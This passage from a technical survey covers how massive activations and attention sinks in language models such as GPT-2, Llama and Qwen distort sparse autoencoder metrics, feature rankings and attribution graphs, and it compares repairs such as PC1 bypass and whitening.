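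The experiment is evidence against treating special tokens as disposable. It is weaker evidence about massive activations, because the examples are markers that open a speaker's turn, not BOS tokens. In Qwen's chat format, such a marker also comes first in the text and so may have a massive activation, but the same type of marker also appears later. The claim that these features encode essential reasoning abilities goes too far, because an improvement in the model's output could have many causes.

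### The BOS token in attribution graphs

Circuit researchers increasingly use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but use a few features to predict a feed-forward block's output from its normalized input. An attribution graph connects the features active on one prompt, and each edge measures how much one feature contributes to another. Researchers then prune the graph to leave mainly the features that contribute to one predicted token.

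A transcoder that excludes the BOS token can miss the main function of the block it models. In layer 2 of Llama-3-8B, that function seems to be producing the massive activations. If the same is true of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope's layer 2 transcoder mostly describes the less important part of what the block does.

McDougall and colleagues built attribution graphs for Gemma 3 1B on the prompt "The National Data Authority (N". Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, needed fewer features than single-layer transcoders to account for a given share of the total influence on the output. McDougall and colleagues do not specify how they treated the BOS token in the graphs for this comparison.

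That choice affects how to read a graph. If the builder applies a transcoder to a BOS token that was excluded from its training data, the resulting features may be meaningless. Recording the block's whole output there as unexplained error keeps the sum complete but adds a large node with no interpretation. Dropping the position makes the graph simpler, but its edges no longer add up to each feature's full input, and a share of total influence covers only the remaining positions.

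Suppose a feature at the last token receives an input of 3.0, of which 0.4 comes through heads that attend to the BOS token. A graph that omits the BOS token accounts for only 2.6. If a different prompt halves the heads' attention to the BOS token, the token's contribution falls to 0.2. The graph would not show this change, even though the change could determine whether the feature passes its threshold.

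McDougall and colleagues note that the connections between transcoder features are linear only if the attention patterns stay fixed. The graph therefore holds the size of each attention sink fixed, even when it includes the BOS token. It can show what a head copied from that token, but not how the massive activation there drew attention away from other tokens.

Restoring the BOS token's missing contribution to a graph is easier than explaining it. Because the BOS vector at each layer is the same in every text, researchers can represent it as one constant node and calculate that node's edges directly from the model's weights and the recorded attention patterns. This requires no features for the BOS token and shows how much of the circuit depends on it.

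## How massive activations distort sparse autoencoders, and the repairs tested

Delisle and Tan measured how much massive activations distort SAEs in ten models: GPT-2 small, four Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, Qwen-2.5-7B, and Gemma-2-2B and 9B. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at a middle layer, with four times as many features as the stream has coordinates and up to 64 active features per token. For most models they trained five SAEs with different random seeds, to see whether the same features appeared each time. Massive activations undermined both the share of variance explained and the ranking of features by the damage from removing them, which are two standard ways of judging an SAE.

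### One token in a hundred

A rare spike can dominate the variance. Suppose ordinary tokens have residual streams of length 10 that point in all directions, and one token in a hundred has a spike of length 500 in a fixed direction. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 500², or 2,475. The ordinary tokens add a total of about 99 across all other directions. PC1 therefore points along the spike and accounts for 2,475/2,574, or 96%, of the variance, although 99% of the tokens have almost no component along it. GPT-2 small is similar. In Delisle and Tan's test text, 1.4% of tokens had very long vectors, and PC1 accounted for 96.9% of the variance.

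Subtracting the mean hardly helps, because the mean in this example has a length of only 5 and the spike shrinks from 500 to 495. Centering solves a different problem, which Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced to coordinates that are large at every token. Before training, a feature with encoder weights $w$ receives the input

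$$w\cdot x=w\cdot\mu+w\cdot(x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation. If the constant first term is very negative, the feature never activates and never learns. In ESM3, a protein model, subtracting the mean cut the share of such dead features at the start of training from 83% to almost zero. All the language models that Simon and colleagues tested could support SAEs without dead features, so spikes at a few tokens are probably the more serious problem for Llama-class models.

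*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proves that one very long vector forces a dominant direction even without centering. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector, $R$ the total squared length of the others, and $\alpha$ the fraction of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction. The strongest direction's share of the total squared length is then at least

$$\frac{c+\alpha}{c+1},\qquad c=\frac MR.$$

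In the example above, a 100-token text has $M = 250{,}000$ and $R = 9{,}900$. Even with $\alpha = 0$, the strongest direction accounts for at least 96% of $M + R$.

The paper uses this bound to explain compression valleys, stretches of middle layers where a text's token vectors lie mostly along a few directions. It measures compression by the entropy of the directions' shares, which is near zero when one direction dominates. Removing the first layer's feed-forward output at the BOS token of Llama-3-8B kept the entropy at 0.4–0.5 bits, compared with 0.02 in the intact model, and eliminated the attention sinks. Other groups place the step-up block in layer 2, so this ablation may work by changing that block's input.

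The proof assumes a single long vector, and several spikes could point in different directions. The vectors at a model's spike tokens point in almost the same direction, however, so they should still produce one dominant direction. Qwen-2.5-7B has spikes at many positions, yet PC1 accounts for 99.9% of its variance.

### A score that mostly measures PC1

The usual error score, FVU, is an average over directions weighted by their variance. To separate PC1 from the rest, let $e=x-\hat x$ be the SAE's error, $e_1$ its part along PC1 and $e_\perp$ the remainder. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up. If $V$ is the total variance, PC1 has $w_1V$ of it and the other directions have $(1-w_1)V$, which gives

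$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb E\|e_1\|^2+\mathbb E\|e_\perp\|^2}{V}=w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, and errors along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term leaves

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}\approx\frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1-w_1}.$$

When PC1 accounts for 96% of the variance, the content error is 25 times the reported error. Delisle and Tan found the approximation accurate to within 0.2% in every model they measured. The table shows six of those models.

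| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% | about 890 |
| GPT-2 small | 96.85% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 30.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.21% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.58% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B have the best total score in the table but the worst content score. They explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave a third of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Ordinary principal component analysis did worse, leaving 47% of that content variance unexplained even with the best 64 components outside PC1 chosen separately for each token.

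Most analysts want to study the content. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for four tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. Average accuracy was 86.4% with or without the first principal component (PC1). With PC1 alone, it was 38.4%, compared with about 35% for guessing evenly among the classes.

The model itself still depends on PC1. Replacing each token's PC1 value with the overall average raised Llama-3.1-8B's loss from 2.60 to 4.61 nats per token, while replacing it with the average for the token's position left the loss at 2.60. This agrees with the earlier finding that massive activations are nearly constant. In Qwen-2.5-7B, using the average for the position raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, presumably because its spikes also occur at varying positions.

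### Many ways to rebuild one direction

An SAE can represent a spike exactly in many ways. Suppose the spike has length 1,000 along PC1. One feature pointing along PC1 can reconstruct it with an activation of 1,000. Two features tilted 60 degrees to opposite sides of PC1 can also reconstruct it, each with an activation of 1,000. Each contributes 500 along PC1, and their sideways parts of +866 and −866 cancel.

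A second SAE might tilt its pair in a different perpendicular direction. Its reconstruction would be just as good, but a feature from one pair would have a cosine similarity of only $\cos^2 60^\circ$, or 0.25, with a feature from the other. TopK limits the number of active features but not the size of their activations, so it does not favour the single aligned feature. Delisle and Tan proved that, for a single isolated direction, infinitely many TopK SAEs achieve zero error.

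Each model's SAEs had between 38 and 106 of these partly aligned features, called tiles, or about 1% of the features in use. Between 0% and 2.6% of tiles recurred with another seed. At GPT-2's longest vectors, about 63 of the 64 active features were at least slightly aligned with PC1 (a squared cosine of 0.01 or more), which left almost no capacity to represent anything else about those tokens.

The proof does not establish that tiles can be swapped freely in a complete SAE. Across eight models, Delisle and Tan retrained only a group of PC1-aligned features from 40 random starts, and none of the retrained groups came within 1% of the original group's error. Each set of tiles seems to be adapted to the other features in its dictionary.

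### The highest-ranked features recur least

Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much zeroing them raised the model's loss, and counted a feature as shared if another seed's SAE contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) applies the same cutoff to the absolute value of the cosine.

In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features failed to recur, whereas 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features would have failed. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 30 of the top 50 failed, compared with 17 of a random 50. The pattern was reversed in the Gemma models, where 4 to 7 of the top 50 failed, compared with 21 of a random 50.

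In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found, in apparent contrast, that reproducible features matter more. Removing random samples of them did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable features. The two results are compatible because tiles are so rare that a random sample contains few of them, even though they can make up almost all of a top-50 list. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility across whole dictionaries.

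Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features differ individually across seeds but span largely the same lower-dimensional region. Tiling is an extreme case in which the relevant region is nearly a single line.

Removing one feature does so much damage mainly because it leaves an error perpendicular to PC1. In the 60-degree example, the removal halves the spike along PC1 and adds a perpendicular error of 866. Delisle and Tan tested the two effects separately by removing either the PC1 part or the perpendicular part of each top-50 feature. In GPT-2, the losses from removing whole features added up to 4.83 nats, compared with 4.71 for removing only the perpendicular parts and 0.06 for removing only the PC1 parts. The perpendicular parts accounted for 88–100% of the effect in four of the worst-affected models and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B.

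This test cannot establish the cause by itself, because ordinary features are also almost perpendicular to PC1 and the Gemma models had similar percentages. Removing the features together is more informative. If their perpendicular parts cancel each other, removing all of those parts at once should do less harm than the sum of removing them individually, and the PC1 parts should show the reverse. Both predictions held in Qwen-2.5-7B. Removing the top 50 features' perpendicular parts one at a time raised the loss by a total of 5.07 nats, while removing them all at once raised it by 1.98. For the PC1 parts, the increases were 0.28 and 4.43 nats.

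In GPT-2, most of the instability in the ranking comes from the first position. When Delisle and Tan left the first token's own prediction out of the loss used for ranking, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. This fits OpenAI's finding that SAE errors especially harm the prediction at the first position.

The choice of ablation also affects the instability. Zero is an unusual value for a tile at a spike token, and so is the tile's average, which is close to zero because the tile is inactive at most other tokens. Replacing active values with other nonzero values of the same feature raised top-50 sharing to 83% in GPT-2 and 96.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. Sharing reached only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B, so zeroing explains much of the instability in some models but not all.

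### Penalizing large activations

Tiles need more total activation than one aligned feature to produce the same spike (in the example, 2,000 for the pair and 1,000 for the single feature). Delisle and Tan therefore added a penalty $\beta\|z\|_1$ on total activation to the TopK loss. In GPT-2, setting $\beta=0.3$ raised top-50 sharing from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the content FVU stayed at 13.9% and the number of active features fell by less than 1%.

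The right penalty strength varies between models. Pythia-1.4B needed only $\beta=0.1$ to reach 94%, and at $\beta=10$ its SAEs used 8 features per token and left 54% of the content variance unexplained. In another GPT-2 experiment, which also capped the size of the gradients, $\beta=0.3$ left about 53 features in use and ruined the reconstruction. The penalty does little harm when it works, but it needs checking in each training setup.

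The penalty also did not concentrate PC1 in one feature, although the simple example suggests it would. In GPT-2, the number of features with a squared cosine between 0.01 and 0.3 rose from 65 to 1,307, and these features still made up 73% of the top 50. They were now mostly the same from seed to seed, which makes the ranking reproducible but does not show that each feature represents a separate concept.

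Older SAEs with ReLU and an activation penalty had stable rankings in all eight models compared, with top-50 sharing of 95–100%. TopK, BatchTopK (which shares one budget of active features across a batch of tokens) and a version of JumpReLU (which gives each feature a threshold) all had unstable rankings in the models with dominant PC1 directions.

Delisle and Tan also tried initializing one feature along PC1 and then training it normally. The median number of tiles in GPT-2 fell from 65 to one and top-50 sharing rose to 68%, but content FVU worsened from 14.9% to 16.5%.

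### Bypassing PC1 or excluding it from the ranking

The main repair that Delisle and Tan propose, PC1 bypass, takes the direction out of the SAE's task altogether. They train the SAE on centered activations without their PC1 component and then add the original component back to the output:

$$\hat x=\mu+b+Dz+\big(v_1^\top(x-\mu)\big)v_1.$$

Here $b$ is the SAE's bias, $D$ contains its feature directions, and $v_1$ is PC1. The model still receives the spike that its attention sinks depend on.

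The repair for an existing SAE leaves the dictionary unchanged and excludes from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removes only 0.7–3.9% of the features in use. The table shows the percentage of features that recur with another seed.

| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50, standard | Top 50, PC1-aligned features excluded | Top 50, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
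| GPT-2 small | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

Exclusion does about as well as bypass on this measure and needs no training, but it cannot improve the reconstruction. Bypass lowered the content error by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 4.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.8–2.2% in the other models. Running Qwen on the standard SAE's output raised its loss by 0.115 nats per token, and bypass cut that increase to 0.065. In Llama-3.1-8B, bypass cut the increase by only 3%.

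Bypass uses one extra number per token, the PC1 coefficient, which could explain part of its advantage. With only 63 features plus PC1, it kept 99% of its improvement in Qwen and 68–80% in the three other models tested.

Neither repair makes the whole dictionary more reproducible. With bypass, between 44% and 68% of all features recurred, about the same as before. Bypass also leaves one direction, PC1, that the SAE does not explain. A circuit diagram would have to include the PC1 coefficient as a separate node, and a circuit that depends on the attention sink might run through it.

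Delisle and Tan found the same effect in crosscoders, SAEs that reconstruct two sets of activations at once, for example from two layers. Bypass raised top-50 sharing from 2–4% to 83–93% on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B.

### Changing the training data

Other repairs rescale or filter the activations before training. Whitening rescales the principal components to make their variances more equal. Delisle and Tan compared whitening with OpenAI's per-token normalization and with filtering by length. They undid any rescaling before measuring errors. The loss columns show the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the residual stream at every token.

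| Training data | GPT-2 content FVU | GPT-2 loss | Qwen-2.5-7B content FVU | Qwen-2.5-7B loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.7% | 4.114 | 32.3% | 2.505 |
| PC1 bypass, 63 features | 13.4% | 4.116 | 20.2% | 2.465 |
| Whitening | 13.4% | 4.136 | 19.6% | 2.465 |
| Per-token normalization | 13.8% | 4.129 | 47.4% | 2.656 |
| Filtering out long vectors | 7,687% | 5.320 | 25,329% | 2.866 |

Whitening worked about as well as bypass in Qwen, though it raised the total FVU to 2.4 times the standard value because it gives PC1 much less weight. Simon and colleagues report that in some layers, mostly of protein and genomic models, a few directions accounted for most of the variance and many features stayed dead even after centering. Whitening also fixed this.

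Filtering had by far the worst results when the SAE ran at every token. The filter removed training vectors more than ten times as long as the median, so the SAE never learned to reconstruct spike tokens and its output on them was very inaccurate. On the remaining tokens in GPT-2, the filtered SAE was slightly better than the standard one, with a content FVU of 13.4% compared with 13.6%. In Qwen it was worse, at 34.3% compared with 27.8%. As with an excluded BOS token, the remedy is to keep the original activation wherever the filter would have removed it.

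Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, changed the encoder instead. A standard feature's input grows with both the length of the activation vector and its alignment with the feature, so a long vector can activate poorly aligned features. They replaced this input with

$$s_i(x)=e^b\,\|x_c\|^a\cos(x_c,w_i)+b_i,$$

where $x_c$ is the activation minus the decoder's bias, and training sets $a$ and $b$. A value of $a=1$ gives the usual dependence on length and $a=0$ removes it. In Qwen3-8B, $a$ settled at 0.26. When each feature had its own exponent, none exceeded 0.5.

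The new SAEs explained 77% of the variance, the same as a standard SAE. Their best single feature for each of eight classification tasks was correct 81.3% of the time on average, compared with 66.7% for the standard SAE. Most of the standard SAE's features with no counterpart in the new one were active mainly on the longest quarter of vectors. That quarter includes many ordinary tokens, so the experiment is evidence about vector length in general, not massive activations specifically. The accuracy gain was only 3.4 percentage points in Gemma-2-2B, and the new encoder did worse on sentiment and in deep layers of models with LayerNorm.

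### Public SAEs

Delisle and Tan also calculated a ratio showing how much the usual score understates the content error in released SAEs. A ratio near 1 means the two errors are nearly equal.

| SAE set | Model tested | Median ratio of content FVU to total FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | Qwen3-8B | 98.8 |
| Qwen-Scope, longest vectors excluded | Qwen3-8B | about 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | 2.1 |
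| Pythia | Pythia-160M | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 1.05 |
| OpenAI's SAEs | GPT-2 small | 1.03 |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.02 |

The low ratios depend largely on the builders' preprocessing. For OpenAI's SAEs, the ratio was 1.03 with normalized activations and 10.9 with the original ones. The tests of Llama Scope and both Gemma Scope sets left out special tokens, as their builders had done, so those ratios don't measure performance at the BOS token. The ratios also vary between layers, which the medians don't show. Gemma Scope's ratio reached 1.56 in a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B.

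### What the repairs changed in practice

Reproducible features may not be useful, so Delisle and Tan tested whether the corrected rankings helped them change a model's choice between "is" and "are". They selected five features from each top-50 list and copied those features' values from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse. An edit counted as successful if it changed the preferred verb and a control edit did not. The control copied values from a sentence where only a noun other than the subject had changed. The table shows success rates.

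| Model | Standard ranking | PC1-aligned features excluded | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

Editing one feature worked almost as well as editing five, so the corrected lists may help mainly by freeing a place for a single feature that represents grammatical number. Doubling the size of the edits raised the success rate with exclusion to 49% in GPT-2 and 47% in Qwen, while the rate with the standard ranking stayed below 1% in both.

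Llama-3.1-8B benefited little. In a related test that edited the SAE's reconstruction, Llama's success rate was 31.9% with the standard ranking, 29.8% with exclusion and 32.0% with bypass. On name completion, exclusion raised GPT-2's success rate from 0.4% to 12.3%, but all of Llama's results were below 1.5%.

Sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a few SAE features, did not improve either. With 20 features, bypass changed average accuracy on four tasks by less than one percentage point in every model. Probes can choose the features most relevant to each task, so a few tiles elsewhere in the dictionary need not affect them. The gain that Naihin and Stambler found may therefore depend on ordinary differences in vector length, which bypass does not remove, though their tasks and models also differed.

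Bypass had mixed effects on interpretability scores. For each top-ranked feature, one language model wrote a description and another used it to predict where the feature would be active. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, bypass raised the score from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.52 to 0.72 in Qwen-2.5-7B, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B. The tiles in Llama are active almost only at the BOS token, which may make them easy to describe even though they reveal little about the text.

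### Gemma and longer texts

PC1 accounts for less of the variance in the Gemma models (69–78%), and their most important features recurred without any repair. The problem also depends on the layer. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounted for only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 features recurred with the standard SAE and 92% with bypass. An analyst should therefore measure PC1's share of the variance at the layer under study before applying a repair.

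Delisle and Tan trained all their language-model SAEs on Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. Short passages exaggerate the problem in models with spikes only at the first token. If the example at the start of this section had one spike in 2,000 tokens instead of one in 100, PC1's share would fall from 96% to 56%.

The public Pythia-160M SAE scored worse on longer texts by total FVU, the usual measure, even though it reconstructed the content slightly better. Total FVU rose about fivefold, from 2.4% on 128-token passages to 11.9% on joined texts of 2,049 tokens, while content FVU fell from 19.4% to 17.8%.

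## Why GPT-2 small gave circuit researchers little warning

GPT-2 small, the model on which researchers developed much of circuit analysis, also has the massive activations that complicate their work on Llama. At the first token, dimension 447 of its residual stream reaches about 3,000, while values at later tokens are mostly about a hundred times smaller. These activations probably caused researchers little trouble because they stay at the first token whatever the text, and because GPT-2 still works without them.

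### Dimension 447

Dial (2025) found that the feed-forward block in the third of GPT-2 small's twelve layers produces most of this coordinate's value. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, instead credit the block in the first layer. Both blocks seem to contribute. Delisle and Tan measured the spike's direction (PC1) at a middle layer and found that these two blocks write more along it than any other feed-forward block before that layer.

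To test whether dimension 447 attracts attention, Dial also raised or lowered it slightly, just after normalization, at the first position of a short prompt beginning with a start token. In the last eight layers, raising it increased later tokens' attention to the first one in 99.9% of cases, and lowering it had the opposite effect. Because the changes were so small, the test shows the direction of the effect but not how much of the attention sink depends on this coordinate.

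When Dial continued training the finished model, the value fell from about 3,000 to about 1,000. Dial suspected the optimizer, because restarting the training had reset its running averages. The training text had also changed, so the cause is uncertain. The fall should matter little to later blocks, because if one coordinate out of 768 is far larger than the rest, LayerNorm turns it into about 27.7 whether it started at 3,000 or 1,000.

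### Early sightings

Sun and colleagues note that Timkey and van Schijndel, who described rogue dimensions in 2021, had seen values of up to 3,000 in GPT-2's second-to-last layer. These values were published three years before the term "massive activations" was introduced.

In December 2021, a researcher at Redwood Research noticed dimension 138 while examining GPT-2 small's embeddings and normalization scales. The model amplifies this dimension before many of its feed-forward blocks, and common tokens have higher values in it than rare ones. The researcher guessed that it holds a first estimate of how frequent each token is. Ran-Milo and colleagues later identified three spike dimensions: 138, 378, and 447. The 2021 investigation covered only weights, so it could not have revealed the large value at the first position.

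*Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes unexplained outliers in GPT-2 models and suggests that they might act as a large-scale bias. Sun and colleagues later concluded something close to this about massive activations. But the outliers Conjecture described were about equally large at every token, which makes them more like outlier features than massive activations. Conjecture's animation of GPT-2 small also covers only the first 64 coordinates, which leaves out all three spike dimensions.

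Heimersheim and Turner came closer in 2023 by measuring the length of residual stream vectors in GPT-2 XL. At ordinary tokens, the length grew by about 4.5% per layer, or roughly fivefold between layers 5 and 41. The first token's vector grew much faster in the early layers, so they left it out of their averages. They reasoned that a start token cannot attend to anything else and so always has the same vector, which would make it easy for the model to cancel what it had written there. Later work found blocks that perform this cancellation in Llama and Qwen models.

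### A spike tied to the position embedding

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so its first layer receives an explicit marker for the first position. Llama has no such vectors, so its early layers have to detect the first token indirectly, from the fact that that token can attend only to itself.

Ran-Milo and colleagues traced GPT-2 small's attention sink to this marker. They ran the first position's embedding $p_1$ through the first feed-forward block on its own and added the result to $p_1$:

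$$\mathrm{EPE}_1=p_1+\mathrm{MLP}_1(p_1).$$

The vector called the effective positional encoding was calculated without using any words, yet its values in dimensions 138, 378 and 447 were each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.

The spike attracts attention partly through a second component that Llama lacks, a learned bias added to every query. If $h_i$ is the normalized vector of token $i$, then, apart from a constant scale, its score for token $j$ is

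$$(h_iW_Q+b_Q)\cdot(h_jW_K+b_K).$$

Multiplying this out gives a term $b_Q\cdot(h_jW_K)$, which is the same for every token $i$. When it is large, all later tokens attend more to token $j$. For the first token, it is unusually large in most heads because the key weights for the spike dimensions are closely aligned with the query bias.

To test this account, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one component at a time and ran the model on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, from ordinary language, mathematics and code. The table shows the average attention in layers 4–11 from tokens in the second half of each text to the first token.

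| Change | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 56.1% |
| Replace the first position's embedding with the second's | 1.7% |
| Remove all position embeddings | 9.9% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Zero the key weights for the three spike dimensions | 36.7% |
| Zero the key weights for three random dimensions | 56.3% |

If tokens spread their attention evenly, the first token would receive 3.4% on this measure. Replacing its position embedding eliminates the attention sink, while erasing the word has almost no effect.

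The spike dimensions explain only part of the sink, since the first token still receives 36.7% of the attention when heads cannot read those dimensions. Dial's plots suggest that this is because the keys of later tokens mostly point away from the queries. Those keys get negative scores, so even a key close to zero could attract a lot of attention.

In GPT-2 small, the marker belongs to the position, so the spike should be very hard to move by changing the text. In Llama-2-7B, a long run of one repeated word can look like a series of first tokens and acquire spikes. This should not happen in GPT-2 small, because each repetition has its own position embedding. Dial did not see the effect in GPT-2 small but had not looked for it specifically.

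### Leaving out the first position

The best evidence on where the spikes occur comes from Delisle and Tan, who calculated PC1's share of the variance with and without the first position. They used about 10,000 tokens per model, in passages of at most 128 tokens, and recalculated PC1 each time.

| Model | All tokens | First position left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with BOS token | 96.6% | 2.9% |
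| Llama-3.1-8B, without BOS token | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

With a BOS token, Llama-3.1-8B is almost indistinguishable from GPT-2 small on this measure. In both models, the dominant direction disappears when the first position is removed. Delisle and Tan found similar results with passages of up to 512 tokens.

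Without the BOS token, Llama-3.1-8B also has spikes at later positions. If the spikes were all about equally large, some 30 to 50 of them among roughly 9,800 tokens, or about one spike in every three passages, would be enough to keep PC1 at 91% of the variance. An analyst could therefore try several prompts without encountering a spike and then find that the next prompt behaves differently.

GPT-2's tokenizer does not add a BOS token by default, so the first tokens in its row were ordinary words. GPT-2 is the only model in the table whose spikes stay at the first position without a BOS token. This fits the explanation based on position embeddings, since the other models encode position by rotating queries and keys. But GPT-2 is the only model of its type in the table, so some other difference could be responsible.

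The Pythia rows show that not all small research models are as convenient as GPT-2 small. Pythia-160M is about the same size but has spikes at later positions. However, Delisle and Tan ran it without a start token, and adding one might confine its spikes to the first position, as it does in Llama-3.1-8B.

This check can easily go wrong, as results from Gemma-2-2B show. Leaving out the first position lowered PC1's share only from 76.5% to 66.7%, but leaving out special tokens as well lowered it to 14.9%. With passages of up to 512 tokens, leaving out the first position changed nothing, probably because the software had padded the front of the shorter passages, so the first entry in the array was often not the BOS token. When Delisle and Tan ran the model without a BOS token, PC1's share was only 8.8% even with every position included.

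### GPT-2 can do without the spike

Owen and colleagues found that zeroing GPT-2's massive activations had very little effect. Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 part from the output of one early feed-forward block at a time. In GPT-2 small, removing it from the third layer's block improved the loss slightly, from 3.929 to 3.913 nats per token. Removing it from the first layer's block gave a loss of 3.926.

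The same change severely damaged two larger models. Applied to the layer 2 block of Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91, and applied to the layer 4 block of Qwen-2.5-7B, it raised the loss from 2.58 to 10.11. Restoring the original PC1 value at the middle layer only reduced Llama's loss to 10.82, so most of the damage had already happened between layer 2 and the middle layer. The effect on Pythia-1.4B was intermediate, with the loss rising from 3.15 to 3.81.

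Two blocks in GPT-2 small write much of the spike. Delisle and Tan changed only one at a time, so the other may have partly made up for the loss. Owen and colleagues avoided this problem by zeroing the spike's values directly.

Ablating PC1 does harm GPT-2 when the replacement value is the average over all tokens. In Delisle and Tan's test, this raised the loss from 3.929 to 4.728, while using the average for each token's position raised it only to 3.933. The overall average probably does harm because it includes the spikes. If 1.4% of tokens have a spike of about 3,000, the average is about 40, and the replacement adds a small piece of the spike to every ordinary token. The damage may therefore come from the change to ordinary tokens, but an analyst could easily conclude from the higher loss that the model needs its spike.

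Conjecture also reported that zeroing GPT-2's outliers had a large effect on the loss. This is compatible with the other results because these outliers were large at every token, so zeroing them changes the activations at every position instead of at just one.

### Prompts, software and habits

When both prompts begin with a BOS token, the spike cancels out in activation patching in both GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-2's spike stays at the first position even if a prompt has an extra comma or no BOS token, whereas Llama's spikes can appear in the middle of a sentence when the BOS token is missing.

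The first position can still cause errors in GPT-2 models, as the failed ROME edits in GPT-2 XL showed. TransformerLens, a common library, made such errors less likely by adding a start token by default, a setting found in its *transformer_lens.loading_from_pretrained module*, with exceptions such as the BLOOM models. The tutorial *How to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* loads GPT-2 small through TransformerLens with one short command, so a beginner who followed it would normally have had the start token without knowing why it was useful.

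TransformerLens can also centre the weights that write to the residual stream, but the spike would still be obvious in a plot of the first token's activations. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, this step subtracts the weights' mean. As a result, the values each block writes to the stream average zero across coordinates. A value of 3,000 in one of 768 coordinates raises the average by only 3.9, so centring would leave it at about 2,996. Centring does not change GPT-2's predictions, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway.

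Circuit researchers may also have had little reason to make such a plot. The name-completion circuit, for example, makes its prediction at the last token, using names that come after the first word. If most GPT-2 studies are similar, researchers could have overlooked the first position without affecting their results.

This part of the explanation is a guess. Delisle and Tan's measurements show that GPT-2's dominant direction comes from the first position, but they don't show where researchers looked. Testing the guess would require counting how many published GPT-2 circuits read from or patch that position. The early sightings suggest that some people knew the first token was unusual and worked around it, which was sensible as long as they were studying something else.

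### Sparse autoencoders were affected all along

The spike did cause trouble in GPT-2's SAEs, but an analyst would have needed at least two SAEs to notice. Delisle and Tan's SAEs looked accurate by the usual score, and removing one feature could raise the model's perplexity by 17%. Only comparing two SAEs shows that most of the top 50 features in one do not appear in the other.

These unstable features also made the top of the ranking look far more important than it was. Zeroing one of the top 50 features raised the loss by an average of 0.097 nats. After Delisle and Tan excluded features aligned with PC1, zeroing one of the new top 50 raised it by an average of 0.013 nats.

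Ranking features differently would not have solved the problem. When Delisle and Tan ranked them by activation times gradient, 12.5% of the top 50 recurred with another seed, and a more elaborate gradient method gave 7%. Doubling the number of features in the SAE did not help much either, reducing the number of tiles (partly aligned features that together rebuild the spike) from 65 to about 64.

A GPT-2 circuit built from the highest-ranked features of a single SAE could therefore have consisted largely of tiles. The circuits researchers traced through attention heads did not have this weakness, because heads are part of the model and do not change when someone trains another SAE.

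## Whether models can be trained without massive activations

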